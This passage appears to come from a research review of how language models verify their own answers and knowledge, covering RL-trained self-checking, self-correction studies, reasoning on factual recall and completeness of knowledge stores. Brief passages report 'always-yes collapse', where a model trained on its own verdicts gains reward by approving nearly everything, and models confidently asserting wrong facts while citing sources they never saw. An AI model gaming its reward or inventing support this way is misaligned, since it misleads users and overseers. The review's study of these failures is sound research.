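These gains required no store of facts, but more reasoning does not always help. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 produced 45% of the facts at both low and medium reasoning effort. Calderon and colleagues compared reasoning with no reasoning, so most of the benefit may come from the first stretch of reasoning. Reasoning may also help less with isolated numbers, because few associations lead to them.

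### How the gap changes with scale

In early work on scaling, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Mind the Gap*) measured the gap differently. They had base models write 128 answers to each question, judge them and keep the ones rated highly. The gap was the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. If 70% of the kept answers and 60% of all answers are right, the gap is 10 points. The relative gap divides this by the room for improvement, here 40 points, which gives 25%.

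On two sets of mathematics problems, the smallest models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. With the more reliable ways of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the logarithm of pretraining compute, but the absolute gap did not. Because these were base models, the result is evidence that the ability to check one's own mathematics emerges as a by-product of pretraining and with scale. On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited. Qwen2 with 72 billion weights solved 9% of the puzzles, but 26% of the solutions it kept after judging them were right.

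On factual questions, however, filtering made little difference. Qwen2 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights answered 14 to 41% of Natural Questions correctly, and filtering changed this by less than one percentage point. Song and colleagues took this to mean that verifying a fact requires the same knowledge as producing it. Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the models had seen these facts often enough to close the gap between the two abilities.

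The method may explain more than either account, because a model that chooses among its own answers can't benefit from recognising a correct answer it never wrote. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, choosing the answer the probe scored highest from 1,000 samples raised average accuracy from 21% to 24%. When the researchers added missing correct answers to the list, accuracy reached 32%.

The trend in mathematics has not held for newer models. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine sets of tasks in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. Older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 improved somewhat by filtering their own answers, while the stronger reasoning models in the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families gained almost nothing, probably because they already check their work as they reason. Filtering answers with a model from another family helped more. Tasks that depended on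 factual knowledge again gained less than mathematics and logic.

Scaling up a model mainly increases the number of facts it stores. Calderon and colleagues found that the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights had not encoded 85% of facts, compared with 23% for the model with 27 billion. Within the family, up to 40% of facts were encoded but not recalled without reasoning. Sok and colleagues found that larger models made fewer errors, but that supplying the first token corrected 40 to 50% of those errors in all but the three weakest models. A larger model therefore has fewer gaps, but a larger share of them involve facts it has stored.

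### Why coverage depends on the question

Coverage awareness is harder because a model can have a fact available for one use but not another. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 can complete a familiar passage for nearly all of the facts tested by Calderon and colleagues, but without reasoning they can answer every direct and reversed question for only around 70% of them. A model that reports a single level of knowledge will therefore be wrong for at least one of these uses.

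A model can underestimate what it knows if it declines whenever no answer comes immediately, because it may be able to answer after some reasoning. In leading models, 10 to 20% of the facts were accessible only through reasoning. To use them, a model has to recognise that its first attempt is inadequate and that further effort is likely to help. Calderon and Yona (2026) say in *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, Google's summary of the study, that it remains unclear how to determine when a model should make that effort.

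A model can overestimate its own knowledge. It may correctly confirm a basketball score but be unable to supply it when the next user asks. A model that has learned an update may still confirm the outdated answer, so its agreement with a user doesn't show that its knowledge is current.

Training a model to predict its own success on only one kind of question doesn't remove the problem. Kadavath and colleagues labelled trivia questions as known or unknown based on the answers a model produced. Those labels don't show whether the model could have recognised the answer, or recalled the same fact if the question were reversed.

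Models abstained just as unevenly in Davidson and colleagues' tests. GPT 5.4 nano declined most requests to produce facts with little coverage, which was sensible because it got none of them right. But no model declined any request to verify, even though nano's verdicts were right only 39% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro often declined to supply old lottery numbers. When asked to judge a set from 2002, it wrote that it couldn't look them up, then accepted them on the grounds that such statements are often accurate.

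## Whether reasoning models check their own work

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, often including phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning on problems that a program can grade. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an early and influential case. The company trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. It did not first show the model any examples of checking.

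During training, the model's average score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. While solving √(*a* − √(*a* + *x*)) = *x*, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and started again from the original equation. The researchers called this an "aha moment" and saw it as a sign that reinforcement learning alone can produce reflection and verification.

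The rise in scores shows improvement much more clearly than the aha moment shows checking. The published extract repeats the same squaring step and breaks off before an answer, so it shows a restart but not a correction. The more frequent use of "wait" may also partly reflect longer solutions, which contain more of every word. "Wait" became common only after training step 8,000, and at about step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum solution length, which it says caused a jump in both length and performance.

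### How rewarding the answer can favour checking

For each question, the training program sampled 16 attempts and compared each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of the group:

*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation.

Training then made the text of attempts with a positive *A* more likely and the text of those with a negative *A* less likely. In a hypothetical group of 16 attempts, 8 include a check and 3 of those are right, while only 1 of the other 8 is right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so *A* is 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. These values add up to about +2.3 for the attempts with a check and −2.3 for the others. Checking therefore becomes more common, although the training program does not test for it.

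This happens only if checking makes a right answer more likely. In *e3*, Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a simple probability model to explain when checking should help. Suppose each attempt fails with probability *p*, attempts are independent, and the reasoning model always recognises a right answer. If it can make up to *k* attempts, it fails with probability *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.8, it succeeds 20% of the time with one attempt, 67% with five and 89% with ten. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, extra attempts are useless, and training can help only by improving the first guess.

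Real checks fall between these extremes. Let *s* be the chance that an attempt is right, *a* the chance that the model accepts a right answer and *b* the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If it keeps trying until it accepts something, its final accuracy is

*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If a model gets 20% of its attempts right (*s* = 0.2), accepts 90% of its right answers (*a* = 0.9) and 10% of its wrong ones (*b* = 0.1), and retries until it accepts an answer, its final accuracy is 69%. If it accepts half of its wrong answers instead, accuracy falls to 31%. If it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, accuracy stays at 20% however many times it tries.

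Setlur and colleagues tested the idea by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on two tasks. In Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target, so checking a solution is much easier than finding one. The model learned to write longer solutions to this task and kept improving when it was allowed to write more than in training. It was poor at checking multiplication of long numbers, and its accuracy on that task rose by no more than 2 points when it was allowed to write 16 times as much. After the researchers fine-tuned it on multiplication solutions that included checks, writing more helped with multiplication too. Those solutions came from a stronger model, so they may also have taught it to multiply better.

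Penalties for wrong answers also mattered. When the researchers removed them and only reinforced right answers, the model checked less and wrote less varied solutions. Penalising short failed attempts raises the relative likelihood of longer ones, which include another check. Imitating correct solutions does not have this effect, because it also teaches the model to stop where those solutions stop.

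A model can also reach a right answer through faulty reasoning, and rewarding only the answer would reinforce that reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted a solution as a success only if its intermediate steps were right too. Training still improved reasoning by this stricter measure, and the improvement began early.

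### Reflections that base models already wrote

The month after DeepSeek's announcement, Liu, Chen and colleagues gave 500 mathematics questions to base models that had received no reinforcement learning (*There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, 2025). Models from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-Math and Rho-Math families already wrote phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again", but Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights wrote none. The researchers did not count "wait", because it doesn't necessarily signal reflection.

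None of these models was DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero. The same team tested it in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Its answers also included "Aha", "wait" and suggestions to verify the problem. R1-Zero produced such reflections more often, but they were not necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

Many of the base models' reflections did no good. Some corrected a mistake, but others introduced one or kept repeating without reaching an answer, and most of the smallest Qwen2.5 mathematics model's reflections appeared in wrong answers. Liu and colleagues think reinforcement learning makes such superficial reflection effective. In their Countdown experiment, the model received a reward of 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 1 for a correct answer. For the first 88 steps, it mainly learned the format, and its answers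 became shorter. Then it began to retry more often, and its answers became longer and more often correct.

Answers can also get longer because of a flaw in the training formula. DeepSeek's method divided the training signal for each attempt by the attempt's length, so each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens received a quarter of the penalty per token in a wrong answer of 1,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favours long wrong answers over short ones, even if the long ones contain no useful checking.

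Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, found that these early habits affect how much a model improves with training. They trained two base models, each with 3 billion weights, using identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. A typical problem is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similar low level, but Qwen2.5 reached about 60% accuracy and Llama 3.2 only 30%. Before this training, Qwen already tended to verify results and to backtrack, or abandon a failing approach, while Llama rarely did either.

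The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on example solutions that showed these habits before repeating the reinforcement learning. This time, Llama matched Qwen. Examples with wrong answers worked as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits. Llama stayed at 30 to 35% when the examples were meaningless filler of the same length, so extra writing was not enough. Further pretraining on mathematical web pages chosen for these habits also brought Llama up to Qwen's level.

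In these experiments, base models learn from text to write checks, some more than others, and reinforcement learning makes the useful checks more common. R1-Zero was never rewarded specifically for checking, so its checking is in one sense an emergent by-product, but not of text prediction alone. Neither stage used a store of facts.

### How often a change of course helps

Phrases that announce a check don't reliably show whether a model is checking its work. Later in training, Gandhi and colleagues' Qwen model stopped writing comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but it still checked its answers, trying one solution after another until it found the right one. A model can also write "let me verify" and then just repeat itself.

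d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, therefore looked for changes of strategy. They trained three small models by reinforcement learning and collected over a million traces, the written reasoning for single attempts, at many points during training. The tasks were cryptic crossword clues, mathematics problems and Rush Hour, a puzzle about moving cars out of the way. GPT-4o judged whether each trace contained a change of course. Only 6.3% did, and such changes did not become more helpful as training went on.

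| Model and task | Traces with a change of course | Accuracy without one | Accuracy with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights, crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, mathematics | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion, mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion, mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion, Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

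Across all traces, accuracy was 6.6% when the model changed course and 29.0% when it didn't. That comparison is misleading because about 70% of the changes came from Rush Hour puzzles, which the model almost never solved. The comparison is more informative in mathematics, where the raw difference for the smallest model was 18 percentage points. It shrank to about 8 when the researchers compared attempts at the same problem, so more than half of the difference arose because the model changed course more often on hard problems.

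Even the remaining 8 points don't show that changing course does harm. A model may change course because an attempt has already gone wrong, much as people who visit a doctor are on average less healthy than those who don't. But the result does rule out the idea that these changes usually mark a successful insight. Changing course had no consistent benefit in larger models either. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, did so in about 0.5% of its attempts at the mathematics problems, and GPT-4o in 2 to 3%.

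Asking the models to reconsider worked better. The models attempted each problem again with an added sentence saying that something was wrong and needed another look. For the smallest model, accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. About 50,600 of 320,000 attempts went from wrong to right, and 23,500 went from right to wrong. The gain was larger where the model had been most uncertain the first time. On crosswords, the two kinds of change nearly cancelled out.

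d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted only changes of strategy, so a model that checks its arithmetic and finds it correct would not appear in their figures. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, covered such cases. They took 3,427 mathematics traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights and located every point at which a model arrived at a possible answer. They counted everything after the first such point as reflection. More than 90% of reflections left the answer as it was, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up 17 to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points.

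A good check should confirm a right answer, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the checks are poor. The models also reflected more on easy problems, where there was less to correct. The study shows that rechecking a finished answer contributes little, but it doesn't show that reasoning models fail to check their work, because it counts checks made before the first answer as part of solving the problem.

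Reflective examples seem to teach models mainly to get the first answer right, rather than to correct it later. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first candidate answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on six candidates scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and later corrections for only 0.3.

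### Training a model to verify

A more direct approach is to reward verification itself. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models in two ways on the same mathematics problems. One version earned rewards for solving problems, and the other only for correctly judging whether its own solutions were right. A program checked these judgments by comparing each solution with a reference answer. Half of the solutions the model judged were right, so it could not do well by always giving the same verdict.

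The researchers then asked both versions to judge solutions written by another model, and to solve problems from six sets.

| Qwen2.5 model | Right verdicts, before training | Right verdicts, trained to solve | Right verdicts, trained to verify | Problems solved, trained to solve | Problems solved, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% | 20.2% | 21.7% |
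| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% | 28.5% | 29.5% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% | 38.9% | 38.4% |

Training the models to solve problems barely improved verification in the smallest model and made it worse in the middle one. But training them to verify made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. They also wrote less, with the largest model averaging 1,152 tokens per problem after learning to verify, compared with 4,458 after learning to solve. At every model size, alternating between the two kinds of training gave higher average accuracy than training only to solve, for example 40.3% compared with 38.9% for the largest model.

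The largest model is an exception to the main claim, since learning to solve improved its verdicts almost as much as learning to verify did. The bar for success was also low for the smallest model, because learning to solve improved its answers only slightly. On one problem set, a majority vote among its answers was right 52% of the time before training, 54% after it learned to solve and 55% after it learned to verify. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models or subjects other than mathematics.

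*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) distinguishes judging a final answer alone from judging the full working. During reinforcement learning, judging final answers improved along with problem-solving, while judging the full working could get worse, though it was still the more reliable method for mathematics and code. A model trained only on answers may therefore get better at recognizing whether a result looks right but worse at finding the faulty step.

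The correct verdicts in Chen and colleagues' training came from reference answers. A developer without such answers might use the model's own verdicts as the reward, but then the model can raise its reward by becoming less strict. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly everything and training no longer improves its answers. The risk is high because the answers a model finds easiest to write may also be those it judges too generously. Models can therefore learn to verify answers, but their training needs some source of correct verdicts.

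### Disabling verification in a small model

Studies of written reasoning can't show whether a verdict such as "this works" results from a comparison inside the network. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a comparison in one network. The researchers trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights on Countdown, with rewards like those for R1-Zero. The model learned to list its attempts in a fixed form, such as "40 + 14 + 20 = 74 (not 28)", and to mark a successful one "(this works)". This fixed form let the researchers inspect the network's activity at each verdict.

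A probe predicted from this activity, with over 90% accuracy, whether the model had found a solution. The researchers suspected that the model compared each result with the target number in the question. They looked for attention heads that focused on the target when a correct result appeared, and found 33 among the model's 576. Switching off all 33 almost always stopped the model from accepting correct solutions, so it kept producing attempts.

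Switching off only three of these heads, all in the same layer, had nearly the same effect, while switching off randomly chosen heads did not. Switching off other sets of heads could also disable verification, so the three are a necessary part of the mechanism in this model but not all of it.

The base model, given examples of the format, used similar parts to check its work. Switching off its equivalents of the 33 heads disrupted verification almost every time, but switching off its equivalents of the three heads had a weaker effect. Lee and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads. In a more general reasoning model with 14 billion weights, they had to switch off 351 heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It would first mark a correct solution as wrong, then write "Wait" and accept it.

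The Countdown result is direct evidence that a model can verify its work without a separate knowledge store, but it covers only the easiest possible case. The question states the target, so the model only has to compare two numbers already in its context. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from checking against general knowledge, where the model must supply the standard of comparison itself. They expect a similar mechanism in that case but did not look for one.

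### Correcting mistakes without outside feedback

Researchers were once more pessimistic about self-correction. In a 2023 study, Huang and coworkers asked models to review and revise their reasoning. According to *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026), the models often failed to repair mistakes without informative external signals. Chen and colleagues cite work by Stechly and coworkers as part of a long-standing view that language models can't verify their own answers. Those findings predate today's reasoning models, and the experiments on trained verification show that the limitation isn't permanent.

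*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) explains that the accuracy gained from self-correction depends on both correcting wrong answers and preserving right ones. If a model starts with 60 right answers out of 100, corrects 10 wrong ones and spoils 6 right ones, its score rises by only 4. Some developers now train models specifically to revise their answers. SCoRe, for example, uses reinforcement learning over several rounds of answering.

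An apparent correction may also change only how the answer is presented. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) tested two large recent models, Hy3 and Nemotron, on grade-school mathematics. A second pass raised their scores by 8 and 9 points, but the gain was zero in cases where both passes gave a readable answer. The models had often run out of space before stating a result, and the second pass supplied it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that checking after an answer fixed only five of DeepSeek-R1's failures, all by changing the format. Some of the gain d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found from asking for a second look could have the same cause.

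*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a finding by Li that weaker models correct a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. This is probably because strong models avoid the careless errors that are easy to fix, so their remaining errors are harder. A model with a low correction rate can therefore still be good at checking its work during the first attempt.

Whether a model corrects an error also depends on whose message contains it. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) gave nine models reasoning with a planted error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and varied whose message it appeared in. Relabelling the message made the models correct the error more often. This fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own. Models therefore sometimes fail to correct a mistake because of how they treat their own text,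 not because they cannot detect the error.

### Why longer reasoning helps less with facts

DeepSeek-R1 shows that reasoning training can help much more with math than with recalling facts. It shares a base model with the ordinary chat model DeepSeek-V3. In *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 scored 39.2% on the AIME 2024 math exam and R1 scored 79.8%. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, R1 scored 30.1%, only about 5 points more than V3.

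In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models three sets of factual questions without search, and varied how long each model reasoned. They asked most of the models to answer only when sure. For most models, accuracy did not rise consistently as they reasoned longer. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini barely changed when it used more than eight times as many tokens.

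More reasoning often produced more wrong answers. On SimpleQA, wrong answers as a share of all questions rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. This measure differs from the hallucination rate, which leaves out questions answered correctly. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer when it reasoned briefly. Two models gave fewer wrong answers with more reasoning, but mainly because they declined more often. Declining accounted for 93% of the errors Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA.

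The written reasoning suggests how a guess can become a confident answer. When asked what year a researcher received an honour, gpt-oss-20b first wrote "maybe in 2005". With more reasoning, it mentioned a CV and a list on a website, neither of which it could see, and ended "fairly sure" of the wrong year. Zhao and colleagues compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. Across the SimpleQA errors they examined, the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through brief reasoning but only 17% of the way through long reasoning. The model then spent the rest of its reasoning returning to that answer.

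They also prove a limit on what extra reasoning can achieve. Let *A* be the correct answer to a question *c*, let *M* be the trained model and let *R* be its final response. Then

I(*A*; *R* | *c*) ≤ I(*A*; *M* | *c*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the model reasons, its response can't contain more information about the fact than its weights already held. If the answer is equally likely to be any of *m* possibilities, the chance of error is at least

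1 − (I(*A*; *M* | *c*) + log 2) / log *m*.

If the model has learned nothing about a birthday, *m* is 365 and the information is zero, so the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. A guess would actually be wrong 99.7% of the time.

Mathematics avoids this limit because the question determines the answer. A Countdown problem, for example, contains everything the model needs except the computation. The model can also check an answer by a different method from the one that produced it, such as putting a solution back into the equation. Code is similar to the extent that a program's behaviour follows from its text, but the text doesn't show whether a package exists. To check a birthday, by contrast, a model has to consult the same memory that produced the date. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise argues that self-criticism can't identify information the model never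 had.

Some reasoning can still help a model recall a fact, as both Calderon and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues found. Zhao and colleagues object only to further reasoning after the model has recalled what it can. A model that can recognise facts it can't produce may also reject some of its wrong guesses. But those guesses are the errors it rates most plausible, so it is likely to reject a smaller share of them than of errors researchers choose at random.

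More reasoning improves accuracy when the model can obtain new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini questions that required finding obscure documents. Without a search tool, nearly 20 times as much reasoning left accuracy unchanged and increased wrong answers by over 10 percentage points. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41% to 53% and cut wrong answers from 17% to 8% of all questions.

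## What an explicit knowledge store can say about its own gaps

A program can check for certain whether an explicit knowledge store contains a particular record. If the record is missing, the right conclusion depends on how complete the store is, which usually can't be determined from the records alone.

### What a missing record means

*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) names two common ways to interpret a missing record, the closed-world and open-world assumptions. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any statement it can't find in the store or derive from it as false. Under the open-world assumption, it treats the statement's truth as unknown. The closed-world assumption suits Reiter's example of an airline database that lists every flight. If the database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller can conclude that the flight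 doesn't fly that route.

The closed-world assumption lets a store hold far fewer records. Reiter described a small store with four teachers, three students and four records of who teaches whom. There are twelve possible pairs, so under the open-world assumption the store would need eight more records of who does not teach whom to leave nothing unknown. With 10,000 physicists and 100 prizes, there would be a million pairs, nearly all of them negative.

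But as Reiter pointed out, leaving out negative facts assumes total knowledge of the subject. This assumption can cause contradictions. Suppose a store records that Anna was born in either Warsaw or Paris. A program can't derive either birthplace, so it treats both as false, which contradicts the record. Reiter proved that a consistent store avoids this problem if each of its facts and rules supports at most one positive conclusion, as in an ordinary table.

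Clark (1978), in *Negation as Failure*, studied programs that infer "not P" when every possible proof of P fails. Clark showed that any conclusion reached this way would also follow if the store's facts and rules were complete definitions. Such a program therefore relies on the store being complete, even if nobody has checked that it is.

Large general stores rarely meet that condition. Wikidata, a database that volunteers maintain for Wikipedia and its sister projects, had 1.2 billion statements in 2023, according to *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023). It still contained only a small part of what is true. Like most such stores, it therefore follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing record can never justify the answer "no".

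### Whether a physicist has won a Nobel Prize

Suppose a store lists winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, and someone asks whether the physicist Francis Halzen, who is not on the list, has won. The answer is "no" under the closed-world assumption and "unknown" under the open-world assumption. If an editor adds a statement that the list includes every laureate through 2025, a program can answer that Halzen had not won by the end of that year.

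The date matters because Halzen won on 6 October 2026, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2026* (2026) announced. The closed-world answer was right on 5 October and wrong the next day, although the store had not changed. The dated answer is still right, and its date shows the user that a question about the present requires a newer list.

A knowledge store therefore shows exactly what it contains, but it shows how much is missing only where someone has recorded or estimated how complete it is.

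### Recording where a store is complete

Razniewski and colleagues define completeness by comparing the actual store, *K*, with an imaginary ideal store, *K*ⁱ, that contains every true fact about the subject. For a query *σ*, such as "all awards won by Marie Curie", *σ*(*K*) is the set of matching records in the actual store. The store is complete for that query if

*σ*(*K*) = *σ*(*K*ⁱ),

and its recall, here meaning the share of true facts it contains, is

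recall = |*σ*(*K*)| / |*σ*(*K*ⁱ)|,

where the vertical bars mean "the number of". If Curie won 37 awards and the store lists two, its recall is 2/37, or about 5%.

A completeness statement asserts that the store gives the same answers to a particular query as an ideal store would. A recorded total, such as 37 awards, gives the denominator for calculating what share of the answers the store holds. If the store lists two awards, a program can work out that 35 are missing, but not which ones. Both methods need a clear definition of what belongs in the ideal store. The member countries of the United Nations are clearly defined, but Einstein's hobbies aren't, because it is unclear whether going for walks or eating chocolate should count alongside playing the violin.

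People already write completeness statements in ordinary language. *Completeness Management for RDF Data Sources* (Darari, Nutt and colleagues, 2018) reports around 24,000 on the film website IMDb, where editors had verified that a title's cast and crew list was complete. The paper proposes a machine-readable format for such statements, with an optional date. A dated statement remains correct when new facts arise later, so it needs less maintenance. *Enabling Fine-grained RDF Data Completeness Assessment* (Darari, Razniewski and colleagues, 2016) presents COOL-WD, a tool for adding completeness statements to Wikidata.

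Programs can combine several statements about which data is complete to check an answer that no single statement covers. Darari, Nutt and colleagues give an example in *Completeness and Soundness Guarantees for Conjunctive SPARQL Queries over RDF Data Sources*, where a user requests the founding members of the European Union and their official languages. Suppose editors have marked the list of founders as complete, and also the lists of official languages for Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. A program that looks up the founders, finds exactly these six countries and checks that each has a complete list of languages can conclude that the whole answer is complete.

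Knowing that a list is complete also makes some negative answers reliable. When a user asks Wikidata for countries that did not found the EU, the results include Spain. That answer is justified only because the list of founders is complete. Otherwise, Spain might be a founder whose record is missing.

Editors can also record individual absences. In Wikidata, they can enter "no value" rather than leave a field blank, for instance to show that Angela Merkel has no children. They can enter "unknown value" when a value exists but nobody knows it. Razniewski and colleagues counted only about 20,600 "no value" entries, or roughly one for every 58,000 statements. In a discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, where developers track work on Wikidata, a draft explanation described "no value" as the community's belief based on the reference, so a recorded absence needs evidence just as any other fact does.

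A store can also lose information about what is absent, even when its source recorded it. *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) describes converting a biodiversity research archive into a knowledge graph, a store that represents facts as links between things. The archive's forms let researchers select "none" if a publication had studied no particular group of organisms. In the graph, "none" became a missing link. Under the open-world assumption, a missing link means only that the fact is unknown, so the publication may have studied a particular group. The project team found no suitable solution in the time available.

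### Estimating what is missing

If nobody has recorded whether a list is complete, a program can try to estimate it. A simple rule, the partial completeness assumption, treats a list as complete if it has at least one entry and as unknown otherwise. Razniewski and colleagues report that this often holds in practice, and that requiring it made inferred negative statements 27% more accurate in one evaluation. But it can fail. Their sample record for Curie includes her Nobel Prize in Physics but not her Nobel Prize in Chemistry, so the rule would imply that she never won the second.

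Totals stated in text are better evidence. If an article says someone had three children and the store lists one, two are missing. Researchers extracted such totals for 86,200 people in Wikidata and found that only 2.65% had a complete list of children there.

Other methods come from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a pond, a biologist can catch and mark seven, release them and make another catch later. If 40% of the second catch have marks, the seven fish were probably about 40% of the population, which gives a total of 7/0.4, or about 17. For a store that many volunteers edit, researchers can treat each edit as a catch and use the formula

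*N* = *D* / (1 − *f*₁/*n*),

where *N* is the estimated true number of items in a class, *D* is the number already in the store, *n* is the number of different items that volunteers edited in some period and *f*₁ is the number edited exactly once. Suppose a store lists 900 paintings, and volunteers edited 200 of them last year, 20 of them only once. The estimate is then 900/0.9 = 1,000, so about 100 are missing. If most items had appeared only once, many more would probably remain unseen.

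In tests on Wikidata, estimates of this type converged on the true number for five of eight classes. The estimates assume that edits resemble random draws from the world. A volunteer who adds a long list at once breaks that assumption, because many items then appear exactly once and the estimate becomes too high.

Programs can also estimate whether a particular list is complete. They may use signals such as whether the list has stopped growing, whether its subject is well known and what other facts the store has about that subject. Researchers gave a rule-learning system some lists that people had checked, and it learned which combinations of these signals predicted completeness. It scored 90 to 100% for nine of the ten kinds of fact tested, on a measure that penalises both missed complete lists and false claims of completeness. The exception was spouses, because it was hard to predict whether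 someone had a spouse missing from the list.

These estimates are much more like the probes that researchers train on language models than like a lookup, and, like the probes, they can be wrong. The store's advantage is that people can read the learned rules and the records they apply to.

Language models can also suggest what a store lacks. Wikidata listed two children for Barack Obama and 75 articles for Albert Einstein, and Razniewski and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether those lists were complete. It correctly confirmed that Obama has two children and put Einstein's total at around 300 articles. They warn that such answers are hard to trust without sources, especially for obscure subjects. For an existing store, they recommend looking first for recorded totals, then for totals in good texts, and using statistical patterns only as a last resort.

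### Checking a claim against a store

The simplest way to verify a claim is to look for a matching record in the store. Rules make it possible to check claims that have no matching record. According to *A hierarchy of faithfulness criteria for knowledge base completion* (2026), a claim either follows from the contents of a consistent store, contradicts them, or is undetermined.

Suppose a store records that Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. That claim then follows directly from the store. The claim that she was born in Paris contradicts the store only if there is also a constraint, a rule limiting which facts can hold together, that each person has exactly one birthplace. Otherwise, the Paris claim is undetermined. The constraint also makes a completeness statement unnecessary, because Curie can't have a second birthplace that the store is missing.

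Constraints can reveal gaps too. Everyone was born somewhere, so a person's record is incomplete if it lacks a birthplace. Dong and coworkers reported in 2014 that 71% of the people in Freebase, then a large public store, had no recorded birthplace. But even obvious constraints may have exceptions. In another discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a contributor suggested flagging "no value" for a date of birth as an error, since everyone was born at some time. Someone replied that the entry might make sense for fictional or religious figures.

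A checker that treats undetermined claims as false will reject correct answers. *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) gives the example of a program that ranks possible answers to "What is located in Quebec?" It placed Rosemère, a correct answer, 146th. Of the 145 answers ranked higher, the knowledge graph correctly listed 137 as being in Quebec. Another seven were also in Quebec but were missing from the graph, so a checker using only the graph would have counted eight errors when there was only one.

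If each record names its source document, a person or program can check whether that document supports the record. They can also check whether two records that agree come from independent sources or from the same one.

### Withdrawing a conclusion when its support goes

Stores also contain conclusions that programs have derived from other records. If someone corrects one of those records, the conclusions based on it may no longer hold. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle described in 1979, deal with this by recording the reasons for each conclusion. The Halzen case makes a short example:

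1. The list of physics laureates is complete up to 2025. (An editor entered this.)
2. Halzen is not on the list. (A program looked this up.)
3. Halzen had not won by the end of 2025. (This follows from 1 and 2.)

If the editor discovers that the list omits an earlier laureate and withdraws line 1, the system also withdraws line 3. The store then no longer justifies an answer either way about whether Halzen had won. If line 3 had independent support, such as a statement from the Academy, the system would keep it.

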